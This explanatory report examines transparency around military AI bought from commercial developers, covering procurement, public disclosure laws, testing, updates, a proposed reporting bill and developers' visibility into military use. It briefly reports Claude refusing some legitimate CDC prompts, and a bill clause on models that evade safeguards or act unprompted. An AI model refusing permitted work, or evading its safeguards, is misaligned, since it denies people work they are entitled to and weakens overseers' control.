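# Transparency about military AI built by commercial companies, and intelligence sharing among allies

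## What transparency means when armed forces buy AI from companies

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use to sort information, make forecasts, recommend actions or steer machines. Most of it learned its task from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Armed forces now buy much of their most capable AI from companies that sell closely related products to the public, so the company knows how it built a system and the military knows how it uses it. Legislators, courts, citizens and other governments know what the company and the military choose to tell them or are required to disclose. In this setting, transparency means how much of this knowledge is shared, and with whom.

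### What armed forces use AI for

Many military uses of AI would be familiar in any large organisation. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists recruitment, training, logistics and equipment maintenance alongside surveillance and targeting. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or War Department in its own recent press releases) announced in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin 2026), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, separates such support work from operational uses, because these raise questions under the law of war that a payroll program does not.

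Intelligence analysis is closer to the fighting. Satellites, drones and intercepts produce far more material than analysts can look at, so software sorts through it first. The best-known case is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to look for vehicles, people and buildings in satellite pictures, video and radar.

A closely related use is target selection, where software proposes what to strike and a person approves or rejects it. The attraction is speed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, recounts a claim by the admiral who then led the US agency in charge of Maven that a team of 20 with these tools had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, according to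 Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, AI at present mostly helps the US military find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from lists the military has compiled over decades.

Autonomous weapons carry out some or all of an attack without a human at the controls. Ukraine flies drones that can complete part of an attack on their own, because Russian jamming often cuts the link to the pilot.

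In all these roles, AI is usually a component of something else. One weapon may contain several AI functions, such as navigation, sensor processing and maintenance forecasts. Goussac and Boulanin point out that these functions may reach the military by different routes: inside a new vehicle, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software for many systems at once. Even finding out whether a given weapon "uses AI" can take some work.

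### The move to commercial suppliers

For most of the twentieth century, a military that wanted an advanced weapon commissioned one. State laboratories did much of the research, and specialised defence contractors built the weapon to a specification the military had written. The process was slow. The F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. But the military knew what it had asked for and could test the finished weapon against the specification.

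Companies lead AI development. Their customers are mostly businesses and consumers, and their products change within weeks or months. The Pentagon opened an office in 2015 to deal directly with Silicon Valley, but relations were uneasy at first. Google was a key participant in Maven until employee protests and resignations led it to leave, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. By July 2025, companies' reluctance to work with the Pentagon had largely gone. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, reported awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which all make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million.

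In May 2026 the Pentagon cleared eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to install their AI on its classified networks, which only people with security clearance can use. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that one of the two network levels holds information classified up to secret and the other holds more restricted data. The article also says it was unclear how the Pentagon would use the tools.

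Ukraine has gone furthest in buying from companies. Its military units can buy directly from an online marketplace with more than 1,000 products, including drones and AI surveillance systems. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, though Goussac and Boulanin found few details about how that review works.

Buying AI from companies changes what a military can know about its own equipment. Under what the industry calls "AI as a service", the supplier keeps updating the product, usually over a cloud connection, so testing and certifying it once is not enough. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a vendor's usage policy, updates or withdrawal of service can also change what an armed force is able to do. This has already happened once. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens and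 fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and then designated the company a supply chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model".

The public can also learn less about military versions of AI models than about consumer ones. Anyone can try a consumer chatbot and read what outside testers make of it, but Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as tuned for government, and the public cannot try those. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found that commercial AI firms, for their part, were more likely to regard the Pentagon's contracting process as opaque than as transparent, although openness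 is a stated aim of public procurement.

### Internal and external transparency

Governments that endorse "transparent" military AI often mean different things by the word. Marijan's paper usefully distinguishes internal from external transparency. Internal transparency is how well a military's own operators, commanders, testers and lawyers can understand, document and audit an AI system. External transparency is what people outside the military, including legislators, courts, the public and other states, can learn about the system and its use.

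Militaries find internal transparency much easier to promise, since it serves their own interest in equipment that works. When Marijan wrote, 54 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which calls for methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". A state could fully meet that standard without telling its own parliament anything. Marijan regards internal transparency as necessary but insufficient, and wants states to add binding rules and exchanges of information. She does not expect full openness, and thinks "translucency" is the realistic goal for the uses that matter most to global security.

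Explainability, predictability and accountability are often all called transparency. Explainability is the ability to say, usually afterwards, why a system produced a particular output. Predictability is the ability to anticipate how the system will behave in given conditions, which a user may be able to do without any explanation of its inner workings. Accountability means that an identifiable person or institution answers for the result. Transparency is broader than explainability, and it supports predictability and accountability without guaranteeing either. Specialists still dispute how much of a system an operator has to understand.

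Marijan also treats transparency as something that changes over time. A team may know a reconnaissance system thoroughly after testing it in Ukraine but know much less about it once the army ships it to a desert. An update can have the same effect. How much is worth knowing also depends on the use. Software that screens recruits mainly needs checks on fairness and privacy, while software that helps decide whom to attack must comply with international law.

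Commercial suppliers fit awkwardly into this scheme. "Internal" suggests that the knowledge starts inside the military and that the only issue is how far it spreads. But a military that uses a commercial model lacks inside knowledge of part of what it operates, and the company's engineers may know the model far better than any officer does. Marijan addresses this through procurement. She proposes that militaries demand detailed records of development, testing and known limitations from their vendors, and check the vendors' self-certification, which developers can game. Buyers' leverage to get such records varies from contract to contract.

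### Who needs to know what

Each audience needs only some of the information about an AI system. An operator with seconds to decide has little use for a description of the training data, and a legislator has little use for a live display.

| Audience | What it needs to know | Kind of transparency | Who mainly holds the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the system is doing now, and in which conditions it tends to fail | Internal | Developer and military testers |
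| Commander | Which tasks the software performs, how reliable it is in this setting, when to overrule it | Internal | Testers and operators |
| Tester | Training data, design, known faults, and what each update changed | Internal | Developer |
| Legislator | Which systems are in service, how much they do without a human, what part they played in failures | External | Armed forces |
| Public | Why the military uses AI, which rules bind it, what happened when a strike killed civilians | External | Armed forces and government |
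| Ally | How far to rely on a partner's AI-generated warnings or targets, and what the partner does with shared data | External | The partner government |
| Rival | Whether an odd movement is a malfunction or an attack, and what limits the other side keeps to | External | The opposing government |

The rival has its own row because both governments gain if each can tell the other's errors from an attack. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025), a later policy brief, gives the example of a drone that strays out of its zone through a classification error, which the other side could mistake for the start of an attack. But anything a government publishes for its citizens also reaches its rivals, so disclosure carries a security risk.

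The public needs transparency both to learn when military AI is at fault and to rule it out when it isn't. After a US strike on a girls' school in southern Iran killed at least 157 people in 2026, people quickly suspected AI targeting. Marijan notes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that later reporting pointed to outdated intelligence as the more likely cause. A military that could show how it chose the target could have established whether the software was at fault.

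Governments can tell allies in confidence some of what they will not publish. They do this through intelligence sharing, which means passing secret information, or judgements based on it, to chosen foreign governments on conditions set by the government supplying it. Transparency therefore includes intelligence sharing as well as public disclosure.

### Three reasons for withholding

Military secrecy is the oldest reason for withholding information, and often a sound one. Details of how a system works could help an enemy feed it false data, disrupt it or copy it. But secrecy also covers matters whose release would do little harm, and it can last a long time. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a 2019 strike in Syria that killed two farm labourers and maimed a third after Maven detected their vehicle. Maven's role became public only years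 later, and the Pentagon never released the results of its second review. Marijan observes that most public knowledge of targeting systems comes from journalists. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* that secrecy can lead to sloppiness and groupthink even among well-meaning officials.

Companies may also withhold information to protect trade secrets. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of vendors that sell AI to governments, though not specifically to armed forces, found that they worried public documentation would let competitors reconstruct how their products work. One called the information "our edge". These vendors also often built on a larger developer's model and could not describe what that developer had not told them. A government that buys through an intermediary may therefore find that its supplier is willing to answer questions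 but lacks the information to do so.

The opacity of the models differs from both because nobody is withholding information. A deep neural network, the type of system behind most current AI, produces its outputs through an enormous number of small calculations that no one designed individually or can read as a line of reasoning. Engineers can test it, but Goussac and Boulanin caution that tests give only a partial picture of how the system performs and fails, and that the source of a failure is hard to find without an explanation of the system's outputs.

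Deeks calls the combination of state secrecy and opaque models a "double black box" in a book of that name. Patel's (2025) review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, explains how private companies make the problem worse. They may overstate a system's reliability or refuse to share data and algorithms even with the government. The military's own lawyers then struggle to trace what a system learned from, and Congress may not know which incidents deserve an investigation.

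A strike in Iraq shows how the obstacles compound. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American operations in the region, said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the officer had described.

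Perhaps the records exist and the spokesperson could not see them. But Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says they have not covered the technology used to choose targets. If a record did show that Maven had flagged the parked car beside which al-Rawi died, an investigator would still need to know which version of the software was running and how it had performed in similar terrain, because Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in desert like that of western Iraq. Some of that information could be a supplier's trade secret. Even with all of it, the investigator might find nobody in the military or at the company who could explain why the model had picked out that car.

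## What AI companies disclose to the public and to military buyers

A military that buys a commercial AI model starts with the developer's public disclosures. For a frontier model, these can run to hundreds of pages, but the developer wrote them for consumers, business customers and regulators. The military has to obtain any further information through the purchase itself, and has the best chance of getting it before signing the contract.

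### Public disclosure

The main public document is the system card, a developer's report on a new model. A typical card gives scores on standard benchmarks and describes attempts to get the model to do harm, for example by helping with a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network or deceiving its user. It also explains what safeguards the developer added and how well they withstood attempts to bypass them. Some cards include results from outside testers, but otherwise the developer decides what to test and what to publish.

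A model card leaves obvious gaps for a military reader. It may show how often a model invents facts when answering public test questions, but not how well it handles intercepted radio traffic in a regional dialect. The card also describes the public version of the model, so its safety results may not hold if the company later tunes a version for government that refuses fewer requests.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score companies' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. For the 2025 edition, they checked 13 companies against 100 indicators covering how each built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies. IBM scored 95. xAI, one of the Pentagon's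 four frontier suppliers that year, tied with Midjourney for last place at 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Military testers would especially want to know about the training data, because it suggests where a model is likely to fail.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned some of this voluntary practice into law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if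 lives are in imminent danger.

SB 53 could in principle require a separate report for a version of a model that a company substantially modified for the Pentagon. But companies may redact trade secrets and material related to national security, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The disclosures it requires therefore reveal more about the commercial model than about how armed forces use it.

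The EU AI Act requires more detail, most of which only regulators and business customers see. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

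However, the Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a general-purpose model to European businesses and also builds a targeting application on it for a defence ministry, the Act still covers the model because its use is not exclusively military. The company must therefore document the model, and the ministry can ask to see the documentation. The Act does not cover the targeting application, so no civilian regulator will check how the company adapted the model, what military data it added or which safeguards it removed. If a police force later adopts the same application, the Act applies to that use.

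The United States has no equivalent federal law. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and reports. Cybersecurity Dive reported that licensed independent organisations would audit their compliance. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, the draft would also override state AI rules for three years. Those rules could include SB 53.

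### The request and the vendor's answers

The best recent evidence on how governments buy AI is *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO studied 13 purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, a targeting aid for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, which supplies the Army with AI infrastructure and testing services. GAO chose the cases for variety, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. It had to pick the military cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities because the Pentagon, unlike most agencies, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI.

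A purchase normally begins with a solicitation, the document in which an agency states what it needs and invites offers. The agency has the most leverage at this point because vendors are still competing. As a condition of bidding, it can require vendors to describe their training data, share their test results, let the agency run its own tests, give notice of updates and report incidents promptly. The agency needs staff who know what to ask for, but officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed (the four plus the Department of Commerce) said they were short of experts such as data scientists and software engineers. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements in order to move quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They are now writing performance measures into the follow-on contracts.

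Agencies sometimes acquire AI without asking for it. For example, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, acquired maintenance software that came with a chatbot. Agencies get new features quickly this way, but a contract without terms for AI leaves them more exposed to what GAO calls model drift, a gradual loss of reliability.

Vendors answer solicitations with claims about their products that are often hard to apply to military tasks. In 2025 Anthropic told DefenseScoop, a US defence technology news site, that it conducted "rigorous safety testing", held an international certificate for AI management, and led public rankings for resistance to manipulation and for avoiding invented answers. The certificate concerns how a company manages AI. The rankings are closer to what a buyer needs, but they measure performance on questions the buyer did not choose.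 This evidence might help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but it does not show whether the model can summarise a battlefield report without dropping the word "not".

For the same article, *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon's AI office whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before their frontier awards. The department had just announced the awards, each worth up to $200 million. An official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping and was following "risk management practices", but declined to add anything and would not say directly whether any money had yet been awarded under the agreements. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond, and Anthropic gave no details of tests done with or for the Pentagon.

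Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, called the reply a missed opportunity. He saw no security reason to avoid even the phrase "test and evaluation", and as head of the centre he had discussed testing with reporters without revealing anything sensitive. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argued that proper assessments take much longer than the Pentagon took to make these awards, and that the models' published results would probably fall short of the usual thresholds for critical military systems.

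The models may have been tested despite the refusal to answer. The official's wording also allows for a sensible plan in which the Pentagon signs broad agreements first and tests each use before relying on it, but nobody outside the Pentagon could tell whether it was following that plan. Shanahan is happy for staff to experiment, provided there is real evidence before anyone depends on the results in operations. Khlaaf objects even to that order, because outsiders may be able to extract military data from a model the Pentagon has tuned on that data.

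### Testing before the award

Agencies can test AI products themselves instead of relying on vendors' results. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to do this before awarding contracts where they can, using data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the data the system will handle in use. If a vendor has seen the test questions, it can train its model to answer them, so a high score means very little. The guidance exempts national security systems, which include most weapons and intelligence software, so it is good advice but not a requirement for much of what the Pentagon buys.

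Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts and compared the results before committing to larger purchases. This approach is practical, but it takes time and skilled testers, and the Pentagon had recently halved its independent testing office when it announced the four frontier agreements. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that AI services are too varied and complex for well-defined universal tests to exist yet.

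What a tester can do also depends on access to the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A government that holds the weights can run the model on its own computers, keep one version fixed while it tests, and try attacks without the developer watching. Without them, it usually has to send questions through a service the company controls and study the answers. Shanahan said it would be "a big deal" if the companies had handed over their weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights".

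Companies have good reasons to withhold a model's weights, which are the most valuable thing a frontier developer owns. A single leaked copy would give a competitor or a hostile state the whole model. Even when a model is placed on a classified network, whether testers may inspect its weights depends on who runs the servers and on the terms of the agreement.

### What the contract secures

An agency's contract with a vendor determines what the vendor must provide. Much of this depends on data rights, the government's legal permission to use, copy, change or share technical information and software. Under US rules, these rights depend partly on who paid for the development and whether the product is commercial. A company that built a model with its own money and sells it to the public is therefore in a strong position to refuse a request for training data or design records. It can claim, often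 truthfully, that these are trade secrets.

Officials in all five agencies told GAO that they found data rights difficult. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, then discovered that it had not secured the right to share the outputs with other federal and state agencies. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme managers and contracting officers to work out which rights they needed to keep future purchases competitive, and still wanted more training. Some of the more experienced officials advised colleagues to worry more about owning the data than the algorithm. An agency that keeps its own labelled images can use them to test or train a competitor's model.

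Price can also be an obstacle. The Army turned down one proposal for the XM-30's targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 lists a measure that would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data, a burden that currently lies with the government. The summary does not explain how the measure would apply to commercial AI models.

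Many advanced AI purchases use an other transaction agreement, a US contract largely exempt from the ordinary procurement rules. GAO says the four frontier awards of 2025 took this form, though DefenseScoop had described them as indefinite-delivery contracts, an ordinary type in which the government places orders as needed, up to a ceiling. With an ordinary contract, the Pentagon could expect standard clauses, including some that let the government examine a contractor's costs. With an other transaction agreement, officials have to decide which protections to include and negotiate each one.

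Companies like these agreements because they are quicker, offer more room to protect intellectual property, and do not require a special accounting system for government work. GAO has warned in earlier reviews that the agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. A well-prepared negotiator could use their flexibility to obtain access for testers, advance notice of updates and incident reports, which no standard clause provides, but an inexperienced one could leave out needed terms and discover this only after signing.

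Existing contracts can also prevent an agency from requiring tests. FEMA needed software to help communities draft disaster plans, and it placed an order under an old contract because it could not have met its deadlines with a new one. The old contract's terms did not allow FEMA to require testing after the award.

### Deployment and updates

Before a system goes live, an official normally has to grant an authorisation to operate, which confirms that its security risks are acceptable. Congress has been trying to speed this up, and the 2026 defence act sets mandatory timelines for officials reviewing cloud-hosted services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The authorisation mainly concerns security, so it does not show that a system performs its task well, such as recognising trucks.

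Once a system is in use, the military learns things about it that the vendor may not know, such as how well it works in local terrain, while the vendor learns about failures at other customers. Both need a reason to share what they learn. A contract can require the vendor to report incidents, but the military also has to keep its own records. FEMA's staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and expected it to do worse on regions missing from its training images. They told the vendor but did not record the finding for colleagues, and FEMA then kept the vendor on for another 12 months. FEMA has since retired the system.

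A software update can invalidate a buyer's earlier testing. Suppose a defence ministry buys software that spots military trucks in drone footage. The ministry tests it on 2,000 images the vendor has never seen, half showing military trucks and half showing only civilian vehicles. The software correctly flags 920 of the 1,000 military truck images and wrongly flags 30 of the 1,000 civilian ones. This 3% false-alarm rate is within the contract's 5% limit, so the software passes.

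Six months later the vendor releases an update that improves detection in poor light. The vendor correctly reports in the release notes that the software now finds 95% of military trucks, up from 92%. But the vendor's test set contained few farm vehicles, and the new version often mistakes flatbed farm trucks for military ones. Its false-alarm rate in the ministry's area has risen to 9%. If drones there film 10,000 vehicles a day, 200 of them military, the analysts' day changes as follows.

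| In one day | Version the ministry tested | Version after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks found, out of 200 | 184 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged, out of 9,800 | 294 | 882 |
| Total alerts | 478 | 1,072 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 38% | 18% |

The analysts had learned to expect about two in five alerts to be real, but now fewer than one in five are. The test report in the ministry's files still gives a false-alarm rate of 3%, but that figure is for a version nobody uses any more. The vendor did not lie and may not know there is a problem.

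Rerunning the original 2,000 images would have exposed the fault in an afternoon, since the new version would have flagged about 90 civilian vehicles instead of 30, exceeding the contract's limit. But to do this, the ministry needs written guarantees of notice before the update, a description of what changed, permission to test the new version first, and the right to stay on the old one if the new one fails. That right is the hardest to get from a cloud supplier, which may want every customer on the same version.

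Small updates to an AI system can have large effects. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and produced other antisemitic messages. Khlaaf attributed this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which xAI had made. If so, a buyer who checked only for a new version of the model would have missed the cause.

Frequent updates also complicate legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the protocol does not define "new", so it is unclear when a much-updated AI system needs another review. There is also pressure to update more often. In a January 2026 memorandum, the US defence secretary called for the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their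 public release.

The General Services Administration repeatedly runs the same tests on the leading models and compares the results over time, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. This approach is workable at least for chatbots, and an armed force could do the same with secret test data if its contracts allow it and it has enough testers.

Agencies rarely share this kind of knowledge. None of the four agencies GAO examined, including the Pentagon, required staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, and officials said they each had to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO recommended that the agencies require this and submit useful contract clauses to a shared repository, and all four agreed. In 2022, the Pentagon planned a toolkit with standard AI contract language, which was still under development in September 2025.

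### Ukraine, the United States and Britain compared

In a report for SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin compare these American difficulties with the experience of Ukraine and the United Kingdom. They reviewed public documents and research, interviewed officials and other experts, and held a closed workshop. They present the three countries as illustrations, not as a representative sample. All three are trying to buy military AI faster, but they differ in how they try to make sure it works.

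Ukraine goes furthest in letting military need decide its approach to military AI. When units choose their own products, they soon find out if one fails against Russian jamming. Products reportedly go through a review first, but the digital ministry has said that it does not intend to regulate AI in the defence sector, so as not to slow innovation. That is understandable in a country fighting for survival. Fast feedback from the front is a good test of whether a drone reaches its target, but a poor test of whether the software misidentifies civilians, because the supplier may never hear about such errors.

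The United States has more written policy. A Pentagon directive requires realistic testing and senior approval for autonomous weapons, and a 2022 plan called for standard contract language on independent testing and on monitoring after deployment. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, using a purchasing route that avoids the usual regulations. It said Replicator would follow its existing policies, but Goussac and Boulanin could not tell from public documents how officials would complete the required reviews in that time.

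Britain has put more effort into shared ways of checking AI. Each part of its defence ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. In November 2025 the ministry began piloting the AI Model Arena, a platform built with the British company Advai that compares models using the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and equipment programmes to five, with a preference for fielding a basic version early and improving it later. The procurement model does not specify how the ministry's commitments on responsible AI should shape a purchase.

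None of these countries publishes enough about results to show which will end up with the most reliable systems. If a supplier promises in writing that its model is reliable, the government can enforce that promise after something goes wrong, but to know beforehand whether the model is reliable, it needs its own testers or an outside body it trusts. Goussac and Boulanin recommend both independent testing and published expectations for suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test procedures. Clear expectations would also help smaller companies, which otherwise have to discover them one negotiation at a time.

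### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 two US senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed requiring the largest suppliers to make some of these disclosures. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the Pentagon 180 days to issue reporting rules. The rules would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

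These companies would have to describe their security measures and say who has access to the model weights and to training. They would report thefts, sabotage and suspected security incidents, as well as cases where a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have to report national security incidents, such as theft of weights, to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, counted from when they discover that the problem is material.

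Two proposals from June 2026 address some of the same issues. Gillibrand introduced a broader bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. PolicyRisk's summary lists its reporting deadlines. In the House, Representative Jackson of Texas offered an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which would add voluntary guidance to the annual defence bill.

| | Gillibrand bill, June | House amendment, June | Banks–Gillibrand bill, October |
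|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that develop or provide frontier models for the Pentagon | AI contractors with access to systems, models or technical information | AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more, with further conditions |
| Theft of weights | Report within 72 hours | No duty to report | Report within 72 hours |
| Material flaws or dangerous behaviour | Report within 7 days | No duty to report | Report within 7 days |
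| Duties on the Pentagon | Test, review and keep records before high-risk uses, and notify Congress | Issue guidance, assess risks and report to Congress | Issue reporting rules and voluntary guidance |

The bill's sponsors stress different dangers. Banks worries about foreign spies and wants the Pentagon to have "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". Gillibrand says the Pentagon is moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The best argument for the bill is that if someone steals a model's weights or finds a way around its safeguards, the developer will probably know first, and every military unit using the model is at risk until it is told. A buyer can negotiate for prompt warnings in each contract, but GAO's cases show how easily busy officials leave such terms out. A general rule would require the warnings even when the officials drafting a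 contract failed to include them.

However, reporting costs money and carries legal risk. A company that certifies every quarter that its information is complete must track staff access, incidents and model behaviour across a product that may change weekly, and it could face legal trouble if a certification is wrong. A collection of reports on the weaknesses of leading AI models would also be a valuable target for the spies Banks is concerned about, so the Pentagon would have to guard it well.

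Industry argues more broadly that cumbersome procedures drive technology companies away from defence work. Goussac and Boulanin report that this view is common among suppliers, particularly newer ones. It has some basis, since commercial AI firms tend to find Pentagon contracting opaque, but the companies making the argument also stand to gain from lighter rules. The $100 million threshold would spare most small firms, and the largest developers already have to prepare similar material for California and the EU. Eight companies signed up for classified work in May 2026 while Congress was openly discussing tighter oversight. Anthropic broke with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models rather than over paperwork.

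The burden could be heavier for a contractor that builds on another company's model. To comply, the contractor would need the developer to disclose who can access the weights and what the developer's tests found, and another contract would have to require that disclosure.

The bill's effect would depend heavily on some of its wording. If "worth $100 million" refers to the ceiling of an agreement, the four frontier awards of 2025 would qualify even if the Pentagon had spent very little under them. If it refers to money spent, a widely used but cheap model might not be covered. The seven-day deadline also starts only when a company discovers that a flaw is material, so the company could spend a long time debating internally whether it is. In the truck example, the bill might not have helped at all, because the vendor didn't know that its update had made things worse. Buyers would still have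 to test for flaws that vendors don't know about.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October 2026, and there has been no sign since of a separate vote on it. It may not need one, since Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defence act. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* presents Banks's reporting requirement as part of that legislation. The House amendment would leave reporting voluntary, so if the defence bill does include the requirement, negotiators from the two chambers may have to choose between mandatory and voluntary reporting.

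## What companies can learn about military use of their models

A developer learns how an armed force uses its model either from the customer or from records made by its own systems. Customers may not report much. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, government customers had given the company only positive feedback on the performance of Claude, its main model. A developer's ability to see the use for itself depends on whose computers run the model and who may read the records.

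### Three ways to supply a model

With a commercial cloud service, each prompt goes to computers run by the developer or a partner, so the provider can scan prompts, block some, suspend a customer or move everyone to a new version. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Restrictions meant for the public can also hinder government work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with the government and its partners to fix it.

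On a classified network, the developer loses most of this information, because it supplies a finished model and learns only what the customer allows. Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers, and the Pentagon has used it through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access or control a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company also could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring software cannot block anything.

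OpenAI says it negotiated much more access. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs its own safeguards on the classified cloud, including classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses), and sends engineers with security clearances to help the government. These engineers might notice a misuse that no classifier would catch. But they could discuss it only with people cleared to hear it, who may not include the executives deciding whether to end the contract.

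A developer that gives a customer the model's weights can no longer see how the model is used, and the customer can retrain it to stop refusing certain requests. Some military uses practically require handing over the weights. For example, a drone that has to keep working under jamming needs to run the model on its own hardware, known as an edge device.

| Arrangement | What the company can observe | What it can refuse | What it can change |
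|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud service | Prompts and answers, within the contract's privacy terms | Single requests or whole accounts | Safeguards and model version, at any time |
| Classified network, Claude Gov | What the customer reports | Future versions | Future versions, which the Pentagon tests before use |
| Classified network, as OpenAI describes it | What its classifiers and cleared staff notice | Requests, if its safeguards can block as well as detect | Safeguards and classifiers |
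| Weights handed over | What the customer reports | Future versions | Future versions |

Claude Gov left Anthropic with little more knowledge or control than it would have had after handing over the weights.

### Policies, clauses and safeguards

A usage policy is a company's list of things customers may not do with its product. The company writes it for many customers and can usually revise it. A contract clause is a term agreed with a particular customer, so neither side can change it alone. A usage policy binds a customer only if the customer has agreed to it, usually in a contract. The Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's policy through the companies whose platforms carried Claude. By January 2026 the version that applied to the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Lin described it as "a purely contractual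 limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

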